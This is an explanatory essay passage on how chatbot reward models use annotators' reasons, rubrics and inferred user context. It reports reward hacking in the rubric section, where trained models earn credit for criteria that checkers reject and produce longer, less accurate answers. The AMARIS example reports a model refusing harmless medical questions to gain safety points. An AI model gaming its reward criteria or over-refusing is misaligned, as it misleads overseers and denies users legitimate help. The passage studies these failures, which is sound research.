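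### Asking for reasons

A written reason could reveal that Ann was thinking of a mother and Ben of a bully. HelpSteer2-Preference collected annotators' reasons along with their choices and tested whether the reasons improve a reward model. It trained one model to write a reason before naming the better answer and another to name the better answer directly. On a standard test, the model that wrote reasons was right 88.1 percent of the time and the other 90.0 percent. On the safety questions, the figures were 90.9 and 93.1 percent.

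Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned better grounds for the choices by itself than it could from people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 examples of free-form writing. The data also excluded unsafe content, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help a model judge harm.

Later data may be less informative. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited annotators' reasons to one or two sentences, and the average length fell from 483 characters to 215. Words related to helpfulness appeared in 16.5 percent of the reasons, down from 39.2 percent. The shorter reasons may just be more concise, but a reason like "A is clearer" adds little to the preference label.

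Machine-written reasons have done better in training. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had a language model explain each recorded choice. They trained a chatbot on the pairs, without a separate reward model, both to favour the chosen answer and to reproduce the explanation. It matched ordinary training with as little as a third of the data. With equal data, its win rate against the starting model improved by 8 to 9 percent.

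But the language model was given the winning answer before it wrote its explanations. It can describe a plausible difference between the answers, which may well be useful for training, but it has no access to what the annotator was thinking. For Ann's vote, it might write that A is more informative without mentioning the mother.

People's explanations of their own choices may also be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 percent of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected Lucifer with the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

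The experiment suggests that a reason written after a choice is weak evidence of why the person made it. Some explanations still matched the original choice, however, so the participants had not forgotten everything. They may also have cared little about the unfamiliar text, so the experiment doesn't establish that Ann would defend a refusal she had rejected out of concern for a worried mother. Wu proposes having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but did not test whether that produces more reliable reasons.

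A further test is whether the content of the reasons matters. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on people's preferences between recorded sequences of actions. In one setting, adding reasons raised the agents' average score with three human judges from 33 to 65 percent, but a general-purpose training constraint that used no reasons raised it to 68 percent. The agents were not chatbots, but studies of chatbot training should include the same comparison.

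### Rubrics and their loopholes

Developers can also write the criteria themselves. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) applies one list of principles to every request, while newer methods use a separate rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each request. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the available points that the answer earns.

For the question about the slur, a rubric might give 3 points for explaining the meaning, 2 for saying that the word hurts people, and 5 for not insulting the user. An answer that explains the word politely but does not mention the hurt scores 8 out of 10. The criteria are visible, so a developer can see that none of them is about the boy.

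The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that such criteria are harder to game than a single score, which a model can raise through superficial features. But models can exploit criteria too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on medical and scientific questions and checked the results with three strong models from different companies. When a weak judge gave the rewards, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. Often the judge had given credit for meeting only one of a criterion's two requirements.

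With a much better judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent, but the answers still got worse in other ways. When the checkers followed the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent covered errors or unwanted content.

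That imbalance matters for harm, because a writer can list what a good answer contains more easily than all the ways it might hurt someone. No human experts judged the final answers, and the researchers did not test hateful or abusive material, so it is unknown how far the figures apply to such material.

Rubrics about offensive content can also repeat the mistakes of thin labels. One in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) penalises any answer that repeats a slur or other abusive content, even in quotation. This does little damage there, because the rubric applies to test requests that a chatbot should refuse. Applied to every request, it would penalise an answer that names a slur to explain why it hurts. The same confusion between using a slur and mentioning it gets counterspeech removed.

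*AMARIS* (2026), a system for revising rubrics during training, gives a medical example in which a model could earn safety points by refusing harmless questions about missed doses or minor side effects. An earlier penalty for refusing had made the model too direct about dangerous doses. The paper proposes a narrower correction that rewards standard guidance that includes when to seek help, and penalises refusals only when the request is clearly harmless and the answer offers no next step. This is closer to a thick description of a bad refusal because it considers what the person asked and whether the refusal gave them a next step.

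Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the chatbot can't learn a template that satisfies a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. Neither method can add considerations that nobody thought to include.

### Leaving the model to infer the context

A strong model might make all this unnecessary by inferring what the user needs. Many requests contain enough clues, and models can also learn from a person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer artificial users' profiles from 32 choices each. With these profiles, their reward model predicted 76 percent of further choices correctly, compared with 53 percent without a profile and 80 percent with the true profile.

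Guessing the context from a single request helped much less. On real votes from a chatbot arena, the same reward model picked the preferred answer 77.2 percent of the time without context and 78.1 percent with a context that GPT-4 had guessed from the request and the two answers. Accuracy rose to 90.9 percent when GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had preferred. This last figure isn't a fair measure of prediction, because the context could give away the preferred answer, but it shows that Pitis and colleagues' model could use a context that fitted the choice.

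The models in these experiments are old. Current ones would probably be better at guessing an unstated purpose, but none of the experiments tested whether they can do it well enough to match people's judgments of harm. Some requests also contain no clue to their purpose, since the mother and the boy could type the same question.

A model that can't tell the mother from the boy could ask why the user wants to know, or give an answer that serves the mother without helping the boy much. Current evaluation may discourage models from asking. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.9.
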